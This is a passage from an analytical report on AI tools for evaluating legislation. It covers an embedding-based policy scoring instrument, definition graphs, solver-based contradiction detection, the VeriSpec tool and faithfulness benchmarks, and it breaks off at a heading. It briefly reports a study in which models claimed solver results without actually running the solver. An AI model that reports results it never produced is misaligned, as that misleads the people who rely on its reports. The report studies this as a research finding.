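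The researchers showed draft rubrics to 24 experts in interviews of about half an hour. Eleven worked in universities or think tanks, six worked in government or had until recently, four worked in companies, and three were entrepreneurs. The researchers found them through their own networks and referrals. The experts commented on the variables but found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise, so the researchers set the weights themselves, using the interviews and an analysis of topics in existing policies.

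Those existing policies are 91 "model policies" that the team chose with the experts' help and sorted by attribute: 10 for antitrust, 28 for industrial policy, 19 for national security, 14 for civil and human rights and 20 for safety. They range from the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, to single sections of the US government's AI Action Plan.

To score a policy, software first cuts it into chunks of 200 words, each of which repeats the last 50 words of the previous one. A bill of 1,100 words gives seven chunks. KaLM, an encoder from the Chinese company Tencent, then turns every chunk and every variable's definition into an embedding. The software compares them by cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is

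cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and each length is √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8.

For each variable, the software keeps only the cosine of the closest chunk. An average over the whole text would bury two paragraphs on whistleblowers in a law of several hundred pages. The score for an attribute is then the weighted sum

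score = Σ_v w_v × max_c cos(c, v),

where v runs over the variables, w_v is the weight of each, and c runs over the chunks. The published tables put the cosines on a scale of 0 to 100.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest online platforms treat rivals and business users, has an antitrust score of 50.31. This is the weighted average of its scores on market concentration (50.90, weighted 30%), mergers (46.04, 20%), enforcement capacity (46.76, 20%), interoperability (56.29, 15%), data access (54.04, 10%) and exclusionary conduct (52.55, 5%).

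Keeping only the closest chunk means that one stray paragraph can determine a variable's score, and a long law is more likely than a short one to contain such a paragraph. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that a single passage may amplify an isolated signal. They reply that similar patterns appear across their methods and data sets, and they leave a formal comparison with other rules for later work. The reply is only partly convincing, because their test on new documents used the same scoring system.

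### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose bill A scores 100 on testing, bill B scores 100 on incident reporting and 50 on whistleblower protection, and both score zero on every other safety variable. The published weights are 25% for testing, 15% for incident reporting and 10% for whistleblower protection, so A gets 25 points and B gets 15 + 5 = 20. If the weights for testing and incident reporting are swapped, A gets 15 and B gets 25 + 5 = 30. A committee that looked only at the totals would now prefer B, though neither bill has changed.

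The order of the instrument's real scores can reverse in the same way. The international standard for AI management systems scores 61.75 on safety, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill, scores 58.23. Swapping the weights of testing and whistleblower protection lowers the standard's score to 59.88 and raises the bill's to 61.52.

Most changes of weight have smaller effects than this because the cosines are close together. Moving ten percentage points of weight from one variable to another changes the total by a tenth of the gap between their scores. Swapping the weights of testing and incident reporting, for example, changes the standard's total by only 0.2 points. But policies' totals are often close, so even a small change can alter their ranking.

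Carvão and colleagues describe the published weights as their own judgments, informed by the data. In their topic analysis of the safety policies, cybersecurity took up about 16% of the text and testing about 14%, but they gave testing a weight of 25% and cybersecurity 15%. Incident reporting ranked ninth of ten topics, but they still gave it 15% because the experts strongly supported it.

The topic analysis was weak evidence of how much each policy emphasises testing. Ten of the 20 safety policies, including the EU AI Act, a cybersecurity order and the whistleblower bill, have identical shares of all ten topics to two decimal places, so the analysis cannot distinguish between them.

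### Closeness of topic and legal force

Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores measure "semantic topical presence rather than legal operative force" and do not show whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something. A clause that requires developers to test their models could therefore score the same as one that exempts them from testing, because both are about the same topic.

Experiments with other encoders suggest how serious this is. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a sentence announcing that additional funding may be available for a grant programme. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the negation scored as more similar than the mild rewording. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the general problem to the way encoders learn the meaning of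 words from the words around them, which a sentence and its negation share. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) reports that deleting the verbs that expressed a stance from search requests barely changed similarity, by 0.036 in one case. Further training made the encoders more sensitive to stance, but probably somewhat less accurate about the topic. None of these results concern KaLM, which may handle negation better.

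Two scores in the instrument's tables fit the warning. A chip-related entry in the US Export Administration Regulations scores 43.89 on the export controls variable, although it is itself an export control. A section of the AI Action Plan that recommends stricter enforcement of such controls scores 66.87. Carvão and colleagues interpret the spread in scores on this variable as disagreement about how central export restrictions should be to national security, but wording is a simpler explanation. The regulation consists largely of technical specifications for circuits, while the plan discusses export controls in the same general language as the rubric.

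Policies with very different aims can also get similar scores. An executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* scores 53.18 on bias and fairness, close to the 55.23 of New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The city's law requires audits for discrimination by race and sex. The order sets conditions on the language models that federal agencies buy, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of them. Many people who support one of these policies would oppose the other.

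Negation is also a problem in the rubric. The safety definition of cybersecurity covers attacks on AI systems "excluding state-sponsored or military cyber threats", which belong under national security. A lawyer would apply the exclusion, but an encoder may place the definition closer to texts about military threats because it contains those words. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026), which compares ethical theories by their embeddings, recommends deleting passages about what a theory is not, because similarity may otherwise reflect the ideas a text discusses instead of those it asserts. The same edit to the rubric would be easy to test.

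Cutting a law into chunks can separate a phrase from the clause that gives it legal effect. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026) gives an example from Brazil's constitution, in which one item names religious bodies and their charities but attaches no consequence to them. The article's opening clause and the items in between together establish that governments may not tax these bodies. A chunk with the item alone would match a definition about religion or charity, but a reader could not tell from it whether the law taxes, funds or protects these bodies. The 50-word overlap helps only when the governing text is nearby.

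Other projects assess something closer to the legal content. Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility (2025) is developing a framework that identifies the components an AI bill should normally have and how fully the bill addresses them. Researchers at MIT used a language model to sort a large collection of AI policies into binding law, non-binding guidance and policies that fit neither category. An office could run a similar classification alongside a topic score to distinguish a statute from a recommendation, but this would still not distinguish a duty from an exemption within the same statute.

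### Why most scores fall between 40 and 65

Most of the instrument's scores lie between 40 and 65. Carvão and colleagues call the absence of extreme values "itself a finding" and take it as evidence that AI policies pursue several goals at once. They also acknowledge that encoders compress similarities into a narrow range, and that the pattern probably reflects both causes. To limit this compression, they chose the encoder that ranked first in January 2026 on MTEB, a standard set of tests for embeddings.

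A high rank offers little protection against this problem. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared the cosines from six other encoders with people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences were. The encoders put the pairs in nearly the same order as people did, but their cosines differed greatly. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another. The encoder that ordered the pairs best was almost the worst at matching the values of the human ratings. Trained encoders crowd their embeddings into a small region, so even unrelated texts can get a high cosine.

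The Sherman Act, an 1890 law against monopolies, scores 41.15 on antitrust and 40.71 on national security, which it does not address. A score of 40 may therefore be near the bottom of this instrument's scale and mean "not about this at all". This is a problem for an evaluator that should report missing provisions, because a bill with no whistleblower clause will still receive a whistleblower score in the forties or fifties.

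Comparisons between policies are also risky. Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination by automated decision systems, scores 53.83 on antitrust, higher than three competition laws: the DMA (50.31), the Clayton Act (47.65) and the Sherman Act (41.15). This is likely because the rubric defines every attribute in terms of AI, so a text full of modern AI regulation vocabulary is fairly close to all 31 definitions. Colorado's law scores above 51 on all five attributes, while the export regulation on chips scores below 38 on all five.

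Subtracting each document's average score from its individual scores would remove part of this effect. Colorado's five scores average 58.0 and the DMA's average 44.6. Colorado's antitrust score is 4.2 points below its average and the DMA's is 5.8 points above, so the DMA would rank higher on antitrust, as most lawyers would expect. Tacheny instead fits a curve that translates cosines into human ratings. In his tests, this made the values of different encoders comparable without changing the order of the pairs, but the resulting scale holds only for ratings like those used to fit it. Applying this method to the instrument would require people to rate how relevant a sample of chunks is to the definitions.

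The extreme scores do make sense. For example, the highest cosine in the published tables, 74.73, is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's score on whistleblower protection. The instrument may work well as a search tool for finding the passage of a long bill closest to a given subject, but nobody has published a test of it for this use.

### Tests on 91 policies and 883 more

Carvão and colleagues report that 73 of the 91 model policies (80%) scored highest on their assigned attribute, but their results table shows 69 (76%). Both figures are far higher than the 31% that always answering "industrial policy", the largest group, would achieve.

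| Assigned attribute | Policies | Highest score on that attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 10 | 10 |
| Industrial policy | 28 | 22 |
| National security | 19 | 16 |
| Civil and human rights | 14 | 12 |
| Safety and security | 20 | 9 |

The match mainly shows that the rubric describes the texts it came from, because the team used the topics of the same 91 policies to choose and weight its variables. Whole-document tests on unseen material are meant to avoid this problem. Many results were also close, with less than one point between the highest and second-highest scores in 16 cases.

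The published scores have some errors too. The text gives the EU AI Act a safety score of 61.41, but its variable scores and weights produce 58.08, the figure in the table. Three different documents have identical scores on all six national security variables, but the weighted sum equals the published total for only one of them. Three laws appear in two groups each, with different scores. One is California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most capable AI models and also plans a public computing cluster. It scores highest on industrial policy in one group and on safety in the other, so it counts as a match both times. The two entries must differ in their text or in how the software processed it, because otherwise their scores would be identical.

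The safety group did worst. The paper reports that its 20 policies averaged 54.7 on national security and 53.3 on safety, though the table gives 54.6 and 52.7. All seven sections of the AI Action Plan in this group scored highest on national security. Carvão and colleagues argue that securing AI systems against attack is both a defence and an operational matter, and that the overlap is a real feature of policy. Some of the experts they interviewed agreed, while others wanted the overlap reduced.

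Their argument is reasonable, but the scores cannot confirm it because some of the overlap is built into the rubrics. In the national security rubric, critical infrastructure counts for 20% of the score and cyber defence for 15%. Cybersecurity counts for 15% in the safety rubric, so a single passage on hacking can raise both scores. The team could check whether the overlap comes from the policies or the rubrics by asking lawyers to mark which passages serve which goal, then comparing the marks with the scores.

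A larger test used 883 US government documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies maintained by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. *Introducing AGORA* describes the collection, which pairs full texts with data on their themes. Most of the 883 documents had no role in building the rubric. GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the instrument each assigned every document to the category in which it scored highest. Their totals were similar for antitrust, civil and human rights, and industrial policy, but they divided documents differently between safety and national security.

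Similar totals don't show that two systems classified each document the same way. If each puts 100 of 200 bills under civil rights, they may have chosen the same 100 bills or entirely different ones. AGORA already has 78 topic tags, 29 of which correspond to the instrument's attributes, so Carvão and colleagues could have calculated precision and recall document by document. Instead, they made manual spot checks against the tags and report no rate of agreement. They take the larger test as evidence that the instrument captures stable features of AI policy, but the test supports a weaker claim, that the instrument produces plausible totals on unfamiliar documents.

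### Do commercial models flatten policies?

Carvão and colleagues also compare their instrument with six commercial models on five policies, one for each attribute. They gave each model the rubrics and the policy text and asked it to score every variable and justify each score. The supplement *Policy Attributes and Rubrics* reproduces part of the prompt. They conclude that commercial models "flatten" what their instrument brings out, and their main example is the DMA.

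| Attribute | The instrument | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 50.31 | 78.75 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 | 77.5 | 83.75 |
| Industrial policy | 39.24 | 1 | 4.17 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| National security | 42.79 | 4 | 3.75 | 11.25 | 3.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil and human rights | 46.00 | 29 | 33.33 | 53.75 | 60.25 | 55 | 45 |
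| Safety and security | 44.43 | 28.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 13.75 | 0 | 11.25 |

The table doesn't support Carvão and colleagues' claim that the instrument captures the DMA's secondary provisions on interoperability, data access and market structure, while the commercial models detect "only the headline category". All six models gave the law between 29 and 60 on civil and human rights, which both they and the instrument ranked second. The provisions named as secondary are also variables in the antitrust rubric, so a high antitrust score is where they should appear. If a flat profile is one with little variation, the instrument's is the flattest in the table, because its five scores span 11 points, compared with spans of 78 to 100 points for the models.

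The results for the other four policies were similar. All six models agreed with the instrument on the highest attribute every time. On three of the five policies, including the DMA, they also agreed on the second highest. The paper describes DeepSeek as collapsing the AI part of the 2026 US defence authorisation act into a single dimension, national security, which it scored at 38.75, but the results show that DeepSeek also gave that text 33.75 on safety and 10 on industrial policy.

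Much of the remaining difference arises because the prompt's scale measures how strong a law's provisions are, whereas a cosine measures how close its topic is. The prompt defines 0 as "not addressed", 25 as a weak or symbolic mention, 50 as moderate, explicit coverage, 75 as strong, detailed provisions and 100 as a central focus with enforceable mandates. On this scale, a law that does nothing for domestic manufacturing, energy supply or job training should score close to 0 on industrial policy. The instrument has no equivalent of 0. Because the two scores measure different things, Grok's 0 and the instrument's 39.24 may both be correct.

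The systems may also have worked from different amounts of text. The prompt takes at most 35,000 characters of a policy, and the DMA is several times longer. Unless the researchers selected excerpts, the models scored the law from its opening recitals, while the instrument could search every chunk.

The models' scores are inconsistent. For the DMA, they differ by 31 points on civil and human rights and range from 0 to 28 on safety. An office that changed vendors could get a very different report on the same law. Carvão and colleagues note that they used one realistic prompt, didn't optimise it for any model and left tests of other prompts for later. They also state that the instrument's more even scores do not imply superiority, yet they recommend commercial models for exploration and "task-trained models" for formal scoring. Their data give some support for the instrument's consistency but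 none for its accuracy, because no person scored the five policies on the same variables to provide a reference standard for both systems.

The paper's terms "task-trained" and "domain-trained" are also misleading. The researchers describe the 91 policies as training data, but they did not train or fine-tune any language model. They used KaLM as Tencent released it, with a rubric they had written and adjusted. They therefore compared two ways of applying the same rubric, which gives no evidence about whether training on policy texts helps. The online prototype on the project's website gets its scores from commercial models, not from the embedding method.

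### The case for visible value choices

Carvão and colleagues argue that every framework for policy analysis, including their own, contains value judgments, and that people should be able to see and dispute them. They find these judgments in the choice of attributes, the weights and the methods. Choosing five attributes implies that these matter more than others, such as the environment or labour rights. The weights rank the variables within an attribute. The method also reflects a value judgment, because scoring the text of a law ignores how officials carry it out. The researchers aim for what policy scholars call neutral competence, which they understand as being open about values and applying them consistently.

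The experts interviewed questioned both the choice of attributes and the design of the rubrics. One objected that industrial policy is a means, while the other four attributes are goals. Others noted that a rubric for antitrust already assumes that concentrated markets are a problem. An industrial policy expert worried that a rubric with many lines would reward bills for intervening in many ways, even when the provisions work against each other. Another expert suggested adding a line on enforcement to every rubric, but the team included one only for antitrust, reasoning that antitrust law depends on enforcement after the fact more than the other fields do. In a separate survey of 16 people, one respondent wanted the national security attribute removed because errors there could be too harmful.

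In response to some of this, the team renamed two attributes and added a feature that links provisions to rubric lines. It also published its code, definitions and weights, so anyone with different priorities can change them and rerun the analysis.

This openness works for the weights, because anyone with the tables can repeat the whistleblower calculation above in a few minutes and see which rankings depend on a contested number. It works less well for the similarity scores. A legislator can object to a weight of 25% for testing, but no one can point to the value judgment that gave the DMA 46.04 on mergers, because that number comes from an encoder with billions of parameters. The passage behind a score is easier to dispute. If the software shows the chunk most similar to the definition, a lawyer can read it and decide whether it creates a duty, grants an exemption or only mentions the subject.

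## Can a model find contradictions and faulty definitions in a draft law?

Ordinary software can find some faults in a draft law from its structure alone. Circular definitions, like the pair in the insulation bill, are the clearest case. Contradictions between rules are harder to find, because a reviewer has to show that both rules cover the same situation.

### Definitions as a graph

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, represents a bill's definitions as a directed graph. Each defined term is a node, and an edge, or arrow, runs from one term to another if the first term's definition uses the second. A cycle is a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. A term's in-degree is the number of arrows pointing to it, and its out-degree is the number leaving it.

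Consider an invented bill on school meals with five defined terms.

| Term | Definition | In-degree | Out-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free meal | A meal that a participating school gives to an eligible pupil | 1 | 2 |
| Participating school | A school that serves free meals | 1 | 1 |
| Eligible pupil | A pupil from a low-income household | 1 | 2 |
| Low-income household | A household with a pupil and an income below €20,000 | 1 | 1 |
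| Pupil | A child aged 5 to 16 who attends a school | 2 | 0 |

A program starts at each term and follows the arrows. Every path from "eligible pupil" ends at "pupil". One path from "free meal" leads to "participating school" and back to "free meal", so the program reports a cycle. This cycle is harmful because a school cannot participate until it serves free meals, and nothing it serves counts as a free meal until it participates. Defining a participating school as one on the ministry's register would remove the problem.

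Pham and colleagues found three terms defined in a circle in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in the US Congress. "Process" means to perform operations on "personal data", the definition of "personal data" excludes "de-identified data", and the definition of "de-identified data" relies on "process". The researchers suggest removing personal data from the definition of "process" and naming the kind of data wherever the bill uses "process". The circularity does little harm, because a reader can recognise storing or analysing data without knowing whether the data are personal.

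The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on credit reports and background checks, contains a worse circular definition. A "consumer report" must come from a "consumer reporting agency", which is a body that assembles information to supply consumer reports. Data brokers have used these definitions to argue that some of the law's requirements do not apply to them, and the federal regulator has acknowledged the circularity.

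A cycle is harmless if someone can apply one of its terms to a real case without first settling the others. An arrow in the graph means only that one definition mentions another term, so the graph cannot show which cycles are harmless. Pham and colleagues propose later work to separate definitions that depend on another term from those that only mention it. For now, a person has to read each cycle that the software reports.

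Degree helps readers decide what to read first. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, another bill, defines 60 terms. "Individual" appears in 36 of the other 59 definitions, so a small change to it could affect much of the bill. The definition of "sensitive covered data" refers to 18 other terms, more than any other. A low degree is harder to interpret. "State" and "clear and conspicuous" both have an out-degree of zero. The definition of "state" is just a list of places, but Pham and colleagues suspect that "clear and conspicuous" is underspecified.

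Many mistakes arise before the graph is built. Legislatures publish bills in formats ranging from tagged files to PDFs, and few of these formats mark where a definition uses another defined term. Software that matches words might mistake the verb "state" for the defined noun, or miss "collection" where the bill defines "collect". Each error adds a false arrow to the graph or leaves out a real one. Pham and colleagues therefore want legislatures to adopt a common format with tagged references.

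### Translating a tax rule into logic

Two contradictory rules may share no defined terms and no opposing words. Formalisation looks for the conflict in what the rules require. A language model translates each provision into logic or code, a person compares the translation with the law, and a solver then tests the translated rules. A solver, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, determines whether any values of the variables make a formula true. To look for a conflict between rules A and B, an office would ask for facts x such that

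A applies to x, B applies to x, and A(x) ≠ B(x).

If the solver finds such facts, a lawyer can work through them by hand. If it finds none, the translations do not conflict, although the original provisions still might.

In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) tried this on section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, the main US tax statute. The section lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the gain from tax. The limit is $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a married couple filing jointly, if they meet conditions that include two years of ownership and use. People who have to sell sooner, for example because of a new job, get a proportionally lower limit. The statute reduces one of the two limits, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't settle which one applies when only one spouse has completed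 the two years. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified this inconsistency, so the researchers knew what a correct answer would look like.

Let h and w be the months that the husband and wife can each count, up to 24. If the couple add up their individual limits, they can exclude

$250,000 × (h + w)/24.

If they reduce the joint limit instead, they can exclude

$500,000 × m/24,

where m is a single number of months for the couple. The section does not specify how to derive m from h and w. In Lawsky's example, the husband has lived in the house for years and the wife for 12 months, so h is 24 and w is 12. Adding the individual limits gives $375,000. Reducing the joint limit gives $250,000 if m is the shorter period and $500,000 if it is the longer one. The two readings agree only if m is the average, 18 months.

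Yadamsuren and colleagues first asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the inconsistency. It failed when they asked for any inconsistencies in the section and when they hinted that two rules sometimes give different outcomes. It succeeded when they asked about the phrase "whichever is applicable", which revealed much of the answer. When they added a logic version of the section to the prompts, GPT-4o again succeeded on only one of the three, and that answer omitted one of the two conflicting limits. They ran each prompt only once in the main test.

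For the formalisation, GPT-4o translated the section into Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. The researchers ran the code and fed the error messages back to the model until it worked. The working program still had four legal errors, which GPT-5 found by comparing it with code that Lawsky had written for the same section:

- It contained only one of the two readings, so it could not detect a conflict between them.
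- It based the reduction on months of use alone, when the statute takes the shortest of three periods.
- It reduced the exclusion even for people who had completed the two years.
- It let one spouse's history count for both.

Once corrected, the program gave the same answer on every run, and an automated search found conflicting cases that nobody had entered. When one spouse qualifies fully and m is the shorter period, the two readings give different exclusions whenever the other spouse can count 1 to 23 months. The gap is widest at one month, when the couple can exclude $260,417 under one reading and $20,833 under the other, which a drafter can confirm with a calculator.

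The researchers report a success rate of 100% for the logic program and 33% for prompting, but the comparison is uneven because they corrected the program against an expert's solution and never gave GPT-5 the prompting test. They acknowledge that they studied one section and one type of inconsistency, with a single human evaluator. The study is good evidence that formalisation can map a known conflict precisely, but it does not test whether the method would find an unknown conflict in a section with no expert code.

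### VeriSpec and the burden of proof

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built VeriSpec to check the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave (*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*). It keeps the rules in ordinary language. They argue that translating rules into logic tends to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must". They tested VeriSpec on OpenAI's Model Spec, which, like a statute, has general rules, exceptions and levels of authority.

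VeriSpec splits the document into 405 rules, each with when it applies, what behaviour it requires and any examples or exceptions that affect it. That makes 81,810 possible pairs, most of them unrelated. VeriSpec therefore sorts the rules by topic and authority into 32 groups of 5 to 26, and Claude Opus 5 examines each group five times.

Claude may report a pair only if it can describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply and argue that no response would satisfy both. It must also check the surrounding text and explain why no exception or example there resolves the conflict. If P is a rule's condition and Q its required behaviour, the pair is inconsistent when

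there is a situation s in which P₁(s) and P₂(s) hold, but no behaviour satisfies both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s).

In one validated case, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which another program will read. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

Two reviewers checked every reported pair. The table compares VeriSpec with simpler methods that used the same model.

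| Method | Reported | Real | Precision | Model cost per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% | None found |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 | 0% | None found |
| Text of each section, with the burden of proof | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules by section, with the burden of proof | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| Topic groups, asked directly | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $15.82 |
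| VeriSpec: topic groups, with the burden of proof | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $11.12 |

The model costs don't include reviewers' time, where the saving is much larger. At ten minutes per candidate, a reviewer would take about 37 hours to read 221 candidates and just over two hours to read 13.

The count of five is uncertain. One of the five pairs a rule that the model "may" follow norms of politeness about a person's self-image with a rule that forbids flattery. A model that declines to flatter breaks neither rule, so the pair does not meet the definition above. Many lawyers would still see a conflict between a permission and a prohibition. Without this pair, precision would be 4/13, or 31%. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions, but that does not amount to confirming them.

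VeriSpec's recall is unknown. Xie and colleagues report that the number of candidates levelled off at the fifth pass, but they stopped there, so a sixth might have found more. The system also compares only rules with the same level of authority, because a higher rule overrides a lower one. A legislature would need to change this to check whether a draft regulation contradicts the act that authorises it.

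Asking a model directly to find contradictions gives unstable results and many false alarms. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), language models reported 120 contradictions in ten privacy policies, of which 18 were real. None of the 18 turned up under every combination of model and prompt. The models still did better than two older rule-based tools, which found no real contradictions.

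### Unvalidated flags in Greek laws

In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) used software to find and retrieve the 20 laws that members cited most in the Greek parliament's 2025 debates. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then flagged 312 passages in those laws as ambiguous: 45% for vague terminology, 25% for leaving details to later ministerial decisions, 18% for circular references and 12% for contradictory clauses.

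Experts have not yet validated any of the four categories. Antonakaki and Ioannidis plan to have two legal practitioners label a sample of 50 flags, and they call the present results exploratory. In a repeat test on five laws, each category's share of the flags varied by no more than three percentage points. The proportions are therefore stable, but the model could be repeating the same mistakes or flagging different passages each time.

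The researchers have more confidence in the flags for vague terms and delegation, because the evidence is in the wording. A simple word search for 59 fixed patterns found 214 instances in the same laws, and its results for these two categories overlapped with Llama's by more than 70%. Llama's extra flags were mainly for circular references and contradictions, the categories the researchers trust least.

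The published examples support this caution. The example of a contradiction is a ban on working more than eight hours a day, with an exception that allows up to five more hours by agreement. The exception may defeat the purpose of the ban, but an employer can comply with both clauses. The example of a circular reference is a provision that applies "as modified by" another article, which amends it. Amendments commonly work this way, and a reader can resolve the references by looking up the amended text. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also expect the model to mistake standard legal phrases for vague terms and delayed starting dates for contradictions.

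When a model flags a provision because it leaves details to a minister, the flag may be correct without revealing a fault, since parliaments often do this on purpose. It is then useful to check whether the minister has acted. One labour law called for a joint ministerial decision within six months, and the researchers found that none had appeared by the time of their analysis.

### Where the remaining errors lie

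Translation errors are most dangerous when the resulting code still runs. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of a model from January 2024. The model sometimes invented functions, which was easy to notice because the code failed. Three other translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong, which the researchers discovered only while preparing the paper. Newer models translate better, but code that runs is still weak evidence of a correct translation. *Closing the Loop* cites a test on French tax law in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's code was syntactically valid, but syntactic validity does not show whether the code matched the law. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) finds that models confuse general rules with their subrules and oversimplify the law's scope.

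Some of the difficulty comes from assumptions that lawyers leave unstated. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines contract clauses such as one that limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might well conclude that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, but a solver can reach that conclusion only if the translation adds the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. Adding that assumption is a legal judgment, so the person who checks the translation should see every such assumption.

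Wang and colleagues also asked five models to run a solver on their own translations and report the result. The models sometimes reported a result without running the solver. Their reported results matched the human labels more often than the solver's actual results did (83.0% against 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6), but did not always follow from the translated rules. An office that relies on formalisation should therefore run the solver itself and keep the output.

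Comparing several formal translations of a provision can make the human check easier. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) has models formalise the same EU provision several times, uses a solver to find cases where the versions differ, and turns these into concrete scenarios. A lawyer can then answer questions about the scenarios without reading code. The method cannot expose a mistake that all the versions share. *Time as Structure* (2026) notes, for example, that two formal versions containing the same misread date will agree. Machine-checked proofs are also limited. Those in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) can confirm that a program matches a formal specification, but a person still has to check that the specification matches the written policy.

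Many false alarms occur because the model misses an exception. For *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted 100 contradictions in a local government's staff policies. GPT-5.1 found 81 of them and raised 29 false alarms when it judged pairs of clauses in isolation. When it also saw the five clauses before and after each one, it found 76 and raised only 5 false alarms. The false-alarm counts exclude reports that paired a planted clause with an unrelated real one, so an office should expect somewhat lower precision. Letting the model search for more context made it less accurate, partly because it used unrelated passages to explain away real conflicts.

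Models still perform worst on references across documents. In the same policies, the models that Sami and colleagues tested found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between two. The method did find five conflicts already in published rules, and people then confirmed these conflicts. For example, one volume of the US Defense Department's personnel manual places people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses, while another requires managers to select a military spouse among the best-qualified candidates.

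The missing document can also resolve a conflict. US tax regulations now settle the question in section 121 by adding the spouses' individual limits, so an evaluator that read only the statute would report a problem that taxpayers no longer face. A report on a new bill should list the other laws and regulations that the evaluator searched, and the date of each version.

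## How often do evaluators agree with sources and experts?

Testers can measure an evaluator's accuracy in three ways. Faithfulness is how often its findings match the source document. Expert agreement is how often it reaches the same judgment as qualified people. Stability is how often it gives the same answer on another run or with another model.

An evaluator can do well on one measure and badly on another. If it accepts the insulation bill's misquotation of the heating report on every run, its answers are stable but wrong. If two hurried lawyers also accept the quotation, the evaluator agrees with the experts too, and only checking the quotation against the report would reveal the mistake.

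### Faithfulness to policy reports

In April 2026 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The study tested faithfulness by asking language-model systems to rate how truthful claims about technical reports were, using six categories instead of true and false. The systems' overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

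Some details come from Pascal's *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a newsletter summary of the full report. ChatGPT-5.5 wrote the summary, so these details are less certain than RAND's own figures. According to the summary, the test has 240 claims about 14 RAND reports, and the six categories are explicitly true, true by inference, partly true, contradicted, unsupported, and disputed within the source. A system that retrieved passages scored 48%, one that received long stretches of text scored 53%, and GraphRAG, which first turns the documents into a network of linked facts, scored 54%. With 240 claims, each score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the test gives little reason to prefer one design over another.

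When the researchers merged the categories into true and false, accuracy rose to between 75% and 80%, but the coarser labels can hide errors. For example, one claim about teachers said that several signs of stress had all increased by a statistically significant amount. The expert marked it partly true because the report did not give "difficulty coping" as a significant increase, but GraphRAG marked it true. A bill's preamble could easily contain a mistake like this.

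The scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. RAND's summary describes the systems as baseline configurations and doesn't name the models. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, drafted many of the claims, so the tested models may be about as old. Abdurahaman and colleagues leave newer reasoning models for later tests, and those models would probably score higher. The gap between coarse and fine categories is more likely to persist, though its size may change.

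It is also unclear what a good score would be. The newsletter summary reports that 16 experts validated the claims but that RAND did not measure how often two experts would independently choose the same category. A system that scores 54% would be much closer to expert level if experts agreed with each other on 70% of claims than if they agreed on 95%.

In a similar test, researchers at Stanford and other institutions had 15 models predict which of six labels professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models struggled but did better when given evidence selected for them. The test measures agreement with fact-checkers, who may draw on any source, so its results don't show how well a model reads a particular document.

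Some errors are already in the text the model is given. Text extracted from a PDF may have a page header in the middle of a sentence or a table with scrambled columns. The Stockholm Environment Institute found that cleaning its policy evaluations first made a decisive difference to data quality. It removed headers, footers and margin text, and extracted tables and figures separately. For the insulation bill, a scrambled budget table could lead the model to report a false funding gap even if its reasoning were perfect.

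### Agreement beyond chance

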